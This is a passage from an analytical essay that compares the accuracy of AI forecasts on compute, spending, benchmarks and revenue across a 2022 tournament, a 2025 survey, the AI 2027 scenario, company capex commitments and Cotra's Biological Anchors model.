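Revenue was the biggest underestimate in the survey, and the respondents' ranges for it were the worst calibrated. This was partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies were making about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct figure, their median would have been about $22 billion and the ratio error 1.4, so the outdated figure may account for about half of the miss. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to growth. Many respondents said they were assuming that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even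 tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion.

The revenue forecast wasn't unusually bad when measured by how early the outcome arrived. At that growth rate, the companies reached the forecast $16 billion about five months before the end of the year. If the best Cybench score rose steadily from 35% to 82%, it also passed the forecast of 62% about five months early. The revenue forecast looks much worse in percentage terms because revenue, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum.

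If revenue counts as a measure of usefulness, the survey shows that test scores were easier to forecast than practical effects. The survey contains no evidence on inputs.

Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion, but the direction of the error was a surprise. Revenue grew faster than a very optimistic group expected, whereas the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful as slowly as the sceptics predict. Public concern lagged, at less than a third of the forecast.

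Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later, and the small gap between their average scores could easily be chance. As in the tournament, people's short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whether to trust their long-run views.

### *AI 2027* was on pace for compute and late on coding

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with numerical predictions for the rest of that year, and graded its own predictions early in 2026. The forecasters are specialists who expected very fast progress. They put all the numbers in a public spreadsheet, so readers can check the grades.

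Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, though it is extremely unsure. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, because Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls within the range that GPT-4.5's cluster and training time imply.

Coding scores rose more slowly than the scenario forecast. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The survey's respondents also overestimated scores on this test.

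The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's measurements at 80% success advanced 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. The team's original published graph contained an error and showed a faster trajectory, and the measurements advanced only 0.66 times as fast as that trajectory. Most readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast as published.

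The predictions about usefulness had mixed results:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario had a leading company reaching that level.
- Research uplift, which is how much faster AI makes AI research, was behind. The team had since decided that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

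Forecasters had little good evidence about uplift. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding output. The two studies covered different people and tools, and the survey relied on people's impressions of their own speed. Even a true doubling of coding speed would raise research output by much less, because researchers also wait for compute.

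### Why the weight on compute changes the grade

The AI Futures Project judged that, overall, progress in 2025 went at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The mean across individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and the median is 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions are about compute, one of the areas where progress was closest to the forecast.

Suppose that the seven compute predictions were exactly on pace. For all fifteen to average 75%, the other eight must average about 53%:

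(7 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.53) ÷ 15 = 0.75.

Now suppose that the predictions fall into four categories, with compute as one of them and the other three at 53%. Averaging the categories gives

(1.00 + 3 × 0.53) ÷ 4 = 0.65.

These numbers are illustrative, and the spreadsheet's are messier, but they reproduce the two published averages. Compute has a weight of 47% in the average by prediction and 25% in the average by category. Giving compute more weight makes the whole scenario look closer to being on schedule.

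The AI Futures Project prefers the average by category because it thinks compute is less central to tracking the pace of AI. Most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. Averaging by category also makes statistical sense, because the seven compute predictions presumably rest on much the same view of how fast companies would build, so they are closer to one successful forecast than to seven. They were still accurate, though, and if the eight other predictions did average only a little over half the scenario's pace, the same people, writing at the same time, forecast compute much better than most of the rest.

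### The three cases together

| | 2022 tournament | Survey on 2025 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 169 superforecasters and experts | 421 volunteers, mostly bullish | a small team, very bullish |
| Time from forecast to outcome | 2 to 3 years | about 1 year | 2 to 9 months |
| Spending and compute | largest run by end of 2024: $35 million (superforecasters) or $60 million (experts) forecast, probably $170 million or more in fact | no question | seven predictions, mostly on pace; largest run uncertain |
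| Test scores and similar | average probability given to the outcomes: 9.7% (superforecasters), 24.6% (experts) | FrontierMath 40% forecast, 40.7% in fact; Cybench 62% forecast, 82% in fact | SWE-bench Verified 85% forecast, 74.5% in fact |
| Usefulness | questions due in 2030 | revenue $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion in fact | OpenAI revenue $18 billion forecast, about $20 billion in fact; research uplift behind |
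| What they forecast best | neither | test scores | compute and revenue |

The tournament participants' errors were all underestimates, both of what AI would cost and of what it would do. In *AI 2027*, the compute forecasts held up, but the main coding forecast was too high.

### Whose forecasts do people remember?

The claim that compute forecasts came true rests heavily on a few well-known ones, such as those in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. People are more likely to quote forecasts that turned out well, and hardly anyone quotes the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million. If only the best of many guesses is still quoted, forecasting will look easier than it was.

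Remembering the forecasters who were right can't fully explain the difference between inputs and capabilities, because people also remember those who correctly predicted a jump in test scores. Selection can only explain the difference if it favours inputs. It probably does, because beliefs about inputs and capabilities tend to go together. People who expected huge training runs mostly expected them because they believed in scaling. They reasoned that companies would pay for bigger runs to get much better models. People who doubted scaling tended to expect smaller runs and weaker models.

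Spending then boomed, so the believers were right about compute. Choosing people who forecast compute well therefore selects believers, whose dates for advanced capabilities were among the earliest. Some of those dates have passed without the predicted result, which makes capability forecasts look worse than compute forecasts. This comparison leaves out the doubters' capability forecasts, which were often wrong in the other direction. If investors had lost interest in 2023, the doubters would have the good record on compute, and people might now be asking why forecasters overestimated both.

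The tournament is a useful check for selection because it collected all its participants' forecasts before the boom and published the group's results regardless of how accurate they were. Its participants forecast spending no better than test scores. *AI 2027* fits the pattern that selection would produce, in which believers were right about compute but expected progress in coding too early. It published its predictions in advance, so its failures could not be quietly dropped. But selection could still have affected which scenarios were graded, because few of the people writing about AI in early 2025 produced one detailed and famous enough for anyone to grade. The same pattern would also appear if compute really is easier to forecast over a few months, and one scenario isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

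The choice of questions also matters, because the tournament, the survey and *AI 2027* did not set out to ask equally difficult questions about inputs and capabilities. The tournament's results so far come from 38 of its 172 questions, mainly those with early deadlines. The survey concentrated on benchmarks that its designers thought relevant to automating AI research. *AI 2027* chose how many compute predictions to make.

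### Different time spans and very few cases

Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead people forecast, as Wall Street's forecasts of capex did. The survey's respondents may therefore have done better on test scores than the tournament's participants mainly because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three. They also knew about ChatGPT, GPT-4 and, in many cases, o3.

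The same problem affects the two revenue forecasts. *AI 2027* forecast that OpenAI alone would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, more than the survey's median for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. That forecast was right and the survey's was far too low, but *AI 2027* came out about four months later, when newer figures were available.

Time spans are easier to compare within a single case. The tournament's questions about spending and benchmark scores both covered the period to the end of 2024, and participants missed on both. In *AI 2027*, the SWE-bench prediction was due within about three months of publication, while the compute predictions ran to the end of the year. *AI 2027* was wrong about SWE-bench but mostly right about compute, despite the later deadline. That makes it somewhat stronger evidence that compute was easier to forecast, though SWE-bench is only one test and the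 survey's respondents misjudged it too.

The three cases are also not fully independent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also helped analyse the survey. Both sets of forecasts cover the same year and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and slower progress than expected on that test that year explains both errors. The tournament's surprises on its three language-model benchmarks are also related, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores.

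A fourth group, the participants in Open Philanthropy's 2019 tournament, overestimated compute. So of the three groups that forecast compute, one was too high, one was far too low and one was about right. With so few cases, a single new one could change the overall result.

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with organisers tracking the accuracy of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. These tournaments would solve the time-span problem and supply many more cases if the same people also forecast spending and compute over the same periods.

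The next results from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about advanced AI, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

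## Were spending forecasts accurate because companies had already committed the money?

Big technology companies order chips, lease sites and sign power contracts one to several years ahead and report the totals to investors, so a forecaster can look up part of what Alphabet, for example, will spend on data centres next year. Executives who forecast their own company's spending have a further advantage because they also decide what to buy, but they don't have the same control over AI test scores.

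If contracts made spending forecasts accurate, the forecasts should be good over the period that contracts cover and worse beyond it. Analysts' capex forecasts for 2026 followed that pattern. They were too low by a factor of 1.1 just after the companies announced their plans, and by a factor of 2.3 a year earlier. But companies also spent more than they had planned, and some people made good forecasts before companies had signed any contracts.

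### How much companies have signed for

Purchase commitments are contracts to buy things a company hasn't yet received. Alphabet had $811 billion of them at the end of June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*). About $200.7 billion of that was due within a year, according to *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Alphabet's capex over those twelve months should fall between the roughly $200 billion it plans for 2026 and the $300 billion or more that news reports give for 2027. Contracts already signed could therefore cover two-thirds of it or more. This estimate is an upper limit, because the commitments include electricity, inventory and content licences, which don't count as capex.

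When Anthropic filed to go public, it disclosed commitments of $900.9 billion by November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) adds that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030.

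| Period | Committed spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $380 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $450 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Its commitments for the following year are already 1.8 times that annual rate, so anyone who read its S-1 could forecast a large increase with some confidence. Anthropic can also afford the increase, since it had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

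Sellers report the same kind of information in their backlogs, the value of signed orders they haven't yet filled. Google Cloud's backlog reached $561 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet expects more than 55% of it to become revenue within two years, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). That would average at least $154 billion a year, about 25% more than Google Cloud's current annual sales rate of $123 billion ($30.7 billion a quarter).

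Adding the backlogs to the commitments would count some contracts twice. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. If Google counts all of that in its backlog, Anthropic alone accounts for a fifth of the backlog, and the same contract also appears in Anthropic's commitments.

Lead times are longer for power equipment than for chips. Dubach reports that buyers of the largest gas turbines were waiting up to six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. A forecaster can therefore learn something about the power supply of 2028 from orders utilities and data centre builders have already placed. Grid connections are less predictable because regulators are still changing the rules. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy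 regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users.

### Some commitments are easier to leave than others

Anthropic told investors that it buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Its contracts last much longer, but their terms vary widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum of about $225 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier breaks the contract. A deal of about $35 billion with Lambda, which rents out Nvidia chips, can end if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time.

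The largest contract that Anthropic can end at will is with SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion. Either company can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. It is also one of the soonest to deliver, with full capacity due in December 2026 at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore still cancel part of its planned spending for 2027.

Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The newer total uses a different basis, so the share may have changed. Even if it hasn't, a lab that runs out of money can't pay for compute in 2035, whatever its contract requires.

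### Projects that slipped or shrank

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a data centre programme in which they planned to invest $500 billion over four years. Eighteen months later, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) described it as facing serious risks. Its sites and other large projects have a mixed record.

| Project | Plan | What happened |
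|---|---|---|
| Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, first eight buildings (1.2 GW) | all complete by mid-2026 | two in use in March 2026; Oracle said then that the rest were on schedule |
| Expansion of the Abilene site to about 2 GW | under negotiation from mid-2025 | OpenAI and Oracle dropped it by March 2026 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (2.45 GW), for Oracle and OpenAI | gas pipeline in 2026 | pipeline slipped to February 2027; site possibly one to two years late |
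| Computing capacity that Microsoft rents from smaller firms | July to September 2026 | part of it slipped to the first half of 2027 |

The Abilene expansion failed partly because the companies couldn't agree on financing and OpenAI, the customer, kept changing its own forecast of how much capacity it would need, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* (2026). The Information gave another reason, which Tom's Hardware found persuasive in *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). Power for the new buildings was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips.

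Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and defended the larger programme, but didn't mention the expansion lease in its statement. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reports that a separate 4.5 GW agreement between Oracle and OpenAI remained on track, and that OpenAI would get the lost 600 MW at other sites. Nvidia paid a $150 million deposit to Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, and helped it try to attract Meta as a tenant. If Meta took the space, which it hadn't confirmed, and OpenAI built elsewhere, the cancellation would have increased total spending.

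Project Jupiter is a clearer case of delay. New Mexico twice refused the route for its gas pipeline (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by ServerNews, expects the lack of gas to delay the site by a year or two. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which companies use to claim that events outside their control have interfered with a contract (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*).

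A delay like this would make a forecast of the site's opening date wrong by a year or more, but would barely affect the accuracy of a forecast of total spending. If Oracle and its partners spread the $165 billion over four years, delaying the whole project would move about $41 billion from one year to the next, about 6% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in 2026.

Microsoft's delay did affect its capex, because the company counts some leases as capital spending. It had forecast $50 billion for the quarter and spent $45.2 billion, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. Microsoft made that forecast only three months ahead and missed by about 10%, roughly the same error as in the companies' January forecasts for all of 2026, though in the opposite direction.

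### Why companies spent more than they had planned

Delays can only push spending below plan, so they don't explain why it came in above plan for three years. The simplest explanation is that commitments set a minimum, and companies kept signing more. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by almost $500 billion between March and June 2026. By the end of September they had reached $924 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Anyone relying on the March figure would have counted only about a third of the September total.

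Anthropic's contracts grew even faster. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026. It then signed contracts worth roughly another $245 billion, including leases.

Companies can also buy compute at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter, if both figures count the same costs. Short-term compute usually costs more per unit, and the purchases helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. This seriously weakens the idea that contracts settle near-term spending, because a forecaster with a complete list of Anthropic's long-term contracts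 could have been wrong by a factor of two about the next quarter's compute bill.

When equipment costs more than companies expected, they also spend more without getting any extra computing. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, listed higher memory and storage costs among the reasons she expects capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027. Unexpectedly high prices may help explain why world AI investment in 2026 exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast while the number of chips was close to his figures. Companies also pay for land, buildings and power before the chips arrive, which would have the same effect. The chip estimates are too rough to show how much each contributed.

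### Forecasts that came true before anyone had signed

Aschenbrenner published his figures in June 2024. If most AI companies buy compute 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, they signed the contracts for their 2026 capacity between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, so he can't have based his figures on those contracts.

Aschenbrenner may have been relying on suppliers' expectations instead. Dubach argues that anyone who followed SemiAnalysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, and that his real contribution was to put dates on them and combine them. Chipmakers have to guess demand years ahead to reserve factory capacity, so their guesses are better informed than most, but they are still guesses. AMD, which had chips to sell, forecast a $400 billion chip market in 2027, and that figure looks likely to be too low.

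Commitments also can't explain why Epoch AI's trend in training compute, extended from GPT-3 in 2020, still fit the largest run in July 2025. No developer in 2020 had contracts reaching five years ahead. The trend held because developers kept finding that bigger models were worth paying for and could raise the money to build them. Participants in the 2022 tournament had no contracts to read either, and their forecasts of the largest training run were far too low. At this range, accuracy depended mostly on whether the forecaster expected companies to keep scaling up.

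### Can forecasts of spending make themselves come true?

A company's capex forecast states what it intends to spend, so it deserves less credit for accuracy than an outsider's forecast would. Suppliers can also help fund the demand they have forecast. Anthropic plans to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners that include Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, all of which supply it with chips or computing capacity. Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of new Meta shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, while Meta was expanding its use of Nvidia's chips.

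These sums are small compared with the spending they support. The $26 billion is about 3% of Anthropic's commitments, and Nvidia's $3 billion is about 2% of Meta's capex for 2026. Suppliers' money probably matters more for projects like the Abilene expansion, where a modest deposit can support a developer until it finds a new tenant. But suppliers' money can't explain why spending exceeded expectations by hundreds of billions of dollars.

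A published forecast could also encourage other people to invest, and Aschenbrenner went on to run a firm that invests based on his own predictions. The effect of forecasts on investment seems hard to measure and unlikely to be large. If optimistic forecasts were enough to cause spending, forecasts for individual sites would come true more often than they do.

### Do surprising models lead companies to spend more?

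Companies build data centres because they expect people to use AI, and people use it more when it gets better. If models improve faster than forecast, companies should eventually spend more than forecast, after a delay while they sign contracts and build. Errors in capability forecasts would then cause later errors in spending forecasts.

Anthropic's accounts contain the best evidence for this. The company earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It linked the increase to having bought its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, which meant the amount of compute stayed fixed when demand surged. It also told investors that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply, which suggests that it had underestimated its own sales. It then bought expensive short-term compute and signed long-term contracts much faster.

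The effect seems to have reached Anthropic's suppliers as well. Anthropic's contract with Google began in April 2026, in the same quarter that Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by almost $500 billion. The contract is worth less than a quarter of that amount, so most of the increase must have had other causes.

The broader record fits this explanation less well. In 2022 language models beat forecasters' expectations on MATH and MMLU by wide margins, and ChatGPT came out that November. Yet the big cloud companies spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. In 2024 their spending rose far more than analysts had expected. Contracts and construction take long enough to make a lag of a year or more plausible, but if the lag is flexible enough, one could match almost any capability surprise to almost any spending increase.

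In 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey were much more surprised by revenue than by test scores, and capital spending again exceeded analysts' forecasts. Companies seem to base their spending more on demand from paying customers than on benchmark scores. If so, errors in forecasting AI's usefulness affected the spending forecasts more than errors in forecasting benchmark scores did.

Just before the four big companies made their January announcements, analysts expected them to spend about $540 billion in 2026. The companies now plan to spend about $730 billion. About $100 billion of that $190 billion gap had opened by the time of the announcements, so models released later in the year can explain at most the remaining $90 billion. Progress during 2025 could explain some of the first $100 billion, but so could fear of falling behind a rival, which would push up spending even if models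 were no better than expected.

The underestimates from 2024 to 2026 are consistent with this influence, and Anthropic's case makes it likely that the influence was real, but there is too little evidence to say how much of the error it caused. Because of this influence, spending and capability forecasts aren't separate tests of a forecaster. Someone who underestimated how useful models would be in 2026 probably also underestimated the orders that followed. But an analyst who reads those orders can forecast 2027 spending well without any view about what the models will do.

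### Spending is evidence of what investors believe

An accurate spending forecast shows that companies and their investors believed AI would be profitable and were willing to act on that belief, but it doesn't show that they were right. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has committed to years of payments while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Revenue has been growing fast enough to close that gap, but no contract guarantees that it will.

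Because companies sign contracts so far ahead, their spending also reflects what they believed a year or more earlier. Investors became more doubtful about this spending in late October 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) says that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in a day after they reported their results, and that investors have begun to weigh the cost of this capital against what it earns. Alphabet still expects its capex to rise significantly in 2027. Forecasts of high spending in 2027 may well come true even if the doubters are right.

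Plans that depend on borrowing would fail sooner. Elon Musk said lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, because his own company competes with such firms to rent out chips, but the delays at Microsoft's suppliers show how much the biggest buyers rely on them. Even the biggest buyers no longer pay for everything out of their earnings. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and Alphabet and Meta plan to raise about $180 billion between them by selling shares. They can raise that much only while investors think AI will earn it back, which depends on what the models trained on this compute will be able to do.

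## Why does a good compute forecast not yield a good capability forecast?

A forecaster who knows how much compute developers will use next year still has to estimate two things to predict what the resulting model will do: how much researchers will have improved the algorithms, and how much effective compute the ability in question needs. Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate both in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. Her median date for when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes transformative AI as AI that produces a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution.

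Her forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was almost exactly right, but many people now think her date was decades too late. In his February 2026 review of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave 2050 for AGI. It is too early to grade her date, but several parts of the calculation behind it can already be checked.

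### Errors multiply, so their logarithms add

The effective compute of a training run is the product of four factors:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × run length × algorithmic progress.

Spending here means the value of the chips used for the run, so a run that lasts twice as long gets twice as much computation from the same chips. Because the four factors are multiplied together, their errors add when measured in orders of magnitude. An error of a factor of two in any one of them shifts the total by 0.3 orders of magnitude. If all four are too low by a factor of two, the total is too low by 1.2 orders of magnitude, or sixteenfold. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is about 0.3 × √4 = 0.6 orders of magnitude, or fourfold.

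Cotra's forecast for 2025 benefited from this kind of cancellation. Her 2020 model assumed a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $490 million, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Her spending estimate was too high by a factor of two and her estimate of FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of 2.5, so her compute forecast was only 20% too low. In 2022 she raised her estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, according to Hadshar, partly because big companies pay less for chips and use them more fully than she had assumed. With the original $1 billion, the new estimate would have made the compute forecast more than seven times too high.

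To turn effective compute into a date, a forecaster also needs the requirement, the amount of effective compute at which the ability appears. Let *R* be the requirement and *E* the effective compute of today's largest run, both as base-10 logarithms, and let *G* be the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year. Then

years to wait = (*R* − *E*) ÷ *G*.

If the forecaster has the requirement wrong by Δ*R* orders of magnitude and everything else right, the waiting time is wrong by

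date error in years = Δ*R* ÷ *G*.

Alexander puts recent growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate *G* is 1.03, and a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about a year. At 2.5-fold a year *G* is 0.4, and the same error moves the date by two and a half years. By the same arithmetic, Cotra's error on the largest run of 2025 moves the date by only about a month.

An error in the assumed growth rate shifts the forecast date more the further away the target is. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, but a forecaster assumes half an order of magnitude. They will predict an ability that is one order of magnitude away a year too late, and one that is twelve orders of magnitude away twelve years too late.

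### Nobody has seen the requirement

Cotra's requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude above what AI developers could do in 2020. She couldn't measure it, so she guessed it from biology. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much training a neural network would need to match it. She did this in several ways, the "anchors" of the report's name, and took a weighted average. The highest anchor, with a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP, was the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution, and most of that total came from nematode worms.

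Other versions depended on how far ahead the AI would have to plan. An AI that must learn from tasks lasting years needs far more training than one that learns from tasks lasting a few seconds, because it gets feedback more slowly. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's measurements have ruled out the version based on seconds, because models can already do such tasks but are not yet transformative. The version based on years also looks unlikely, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces.

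Alexander's main defence of the anchors is that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The model's dates barely change if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead. Critics answer that averaging different guesses works only if the process that produces them is sound. They take the worm estimate as a sign that it isn't, which leaves little reason to trust the middle estimates, even if the average is close to them.

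Progress since 2020 can't settle this. Training Grok 4 took about 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than training GPT-3, and five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year adds another 2.4. By mid-2025 developers had therefore covered about 5.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude, a little under half. Whether the 2025 models were about halfway to transformative AI on a logarithmic scale is a matter of opinion.

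Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has argued that the requirement matters far more than anything else in the model. In 2023 he wrote that replacing only Cotra's requirement with one he found reasonable moved the median date to something like 2030. By the formula above, her growth rates produce about 4.6 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2030, so his median requirement would have been more than seven orders of magnitude below hers, or around 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

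Hadshar found that the other inputs also matter a great deal under Cotra's requirement. Putting the 2022 tournament superforecasters' median inputs into the model moved its median date from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from their forecasts that spending on the largest run would take 8.4 years to double and computing prices 4.1 years to halve, compared with 2.5 years for each in Cotra's model. These results are compatible with Kokotajlo's, because with a requirement as low as his, even the superforecasters' slow growth would allow early dates.

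Later models had the same problem. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also written for Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI's GATE added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that both set the compute requirement using Cotra's method. Davidson also needed a quantity that nobody had observed, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. According to Open Philanthropy, his best guess was four orders of magnitude. His simulation crossed this gap in a median of three years, faster than the 3.9 years it would take at 10.7-fold annual growth, because AI was by then helping with the research.

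### Most of the growth error was in algorithms

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, in which Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, and they left out the lengthening of training runs. They expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, but it was 200%, a threefold yearly gain instead of a 1.3-fold one.

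The logarithms show how much of the gap comes from each source. The compute forecast in the first row is the 3.6-fold total divided by the 1.3-fold algorithmic gain.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Outcome | Difference, orders of magnitude a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (spending, prices and run length) | 2.8× | 3.6× | 0.11 | 23% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× | 0.36 | 77% |
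| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 0.47 | 100% |

Alexander gives 3.6-fold as both the forecast and the actual growth in compute, so one of the two could be a slip. The figure is about right for Cotra's forecast up to 2025. She expected spending on the largest run to rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.2-fold a year. With prices halving every 2.5 years and algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, the total is about 3.75-fold a year. After 2025 she expected spending to double only every 2.5 years, which cuts the total to about 2.3-fold. Davidson's interactive model used about 2.5-fold.

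Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover twelve orders of magnitude by about 2042. With Cotra's own inputs, in which growth slows after 2025, that takes until 2051, almost exactly her published median. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in this simplified version of her model.

| What changes | Algorithmic gain per year | Twelve orders of magnitude reached |
|---|---|---|
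| Nothing | 1.3× | 2051 |
| Algorithms improve at the rate she had measured data for | 1.7× | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve at a later estimate for the same test | 2.5× | 2037 |
| Algorithms improve at Epoch AI's rate for language models | 3.0× | 2035 |
| Compute grows 3.6-fold a year throughout | 1.3× | 2038 |
| Both compute and algorithms at the measured rates | 3.0× | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate up to 2025, but the date also depended on her assumption that spending would slow afterwards. Correcting only that assumption moves the date by thirteen years, while correcting only algorithmic progress moves it by sixteen. The row with 3.6-fold growth is based on compute growing at its recent pace into the 2030s, which may not happen.

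The table also leaves out the full model's limit on how much algorithms could ever improve, which Cotra set at about five orders of magnitude for the evolution anchor and lower for some others. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach the five-order limit in about ten years, and the date in the fourth row would be about 2044 instead of 2035. Correcting her model would therefore require changing the limit as well as the rate.

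### Why the algorithm forecast was so low

Cotra said this was the weakest part of the report. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. They also found that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years.

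An older survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra adjusted the figures towards slower progress, to halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because large groups of researchers had worked directly on these narrow, well-defined tests, whereas nobody could work directly on transformative AI before it existed. She added that many readers would want a different adjustment, some of them in the opposite direction.

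Alexander thinks her source misled her because AlexNet's performance had become easy to match. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already made most of the simple improvements on easy tasks but still have many to make on hard ones, and Alexander considers frontier AI a hard task.

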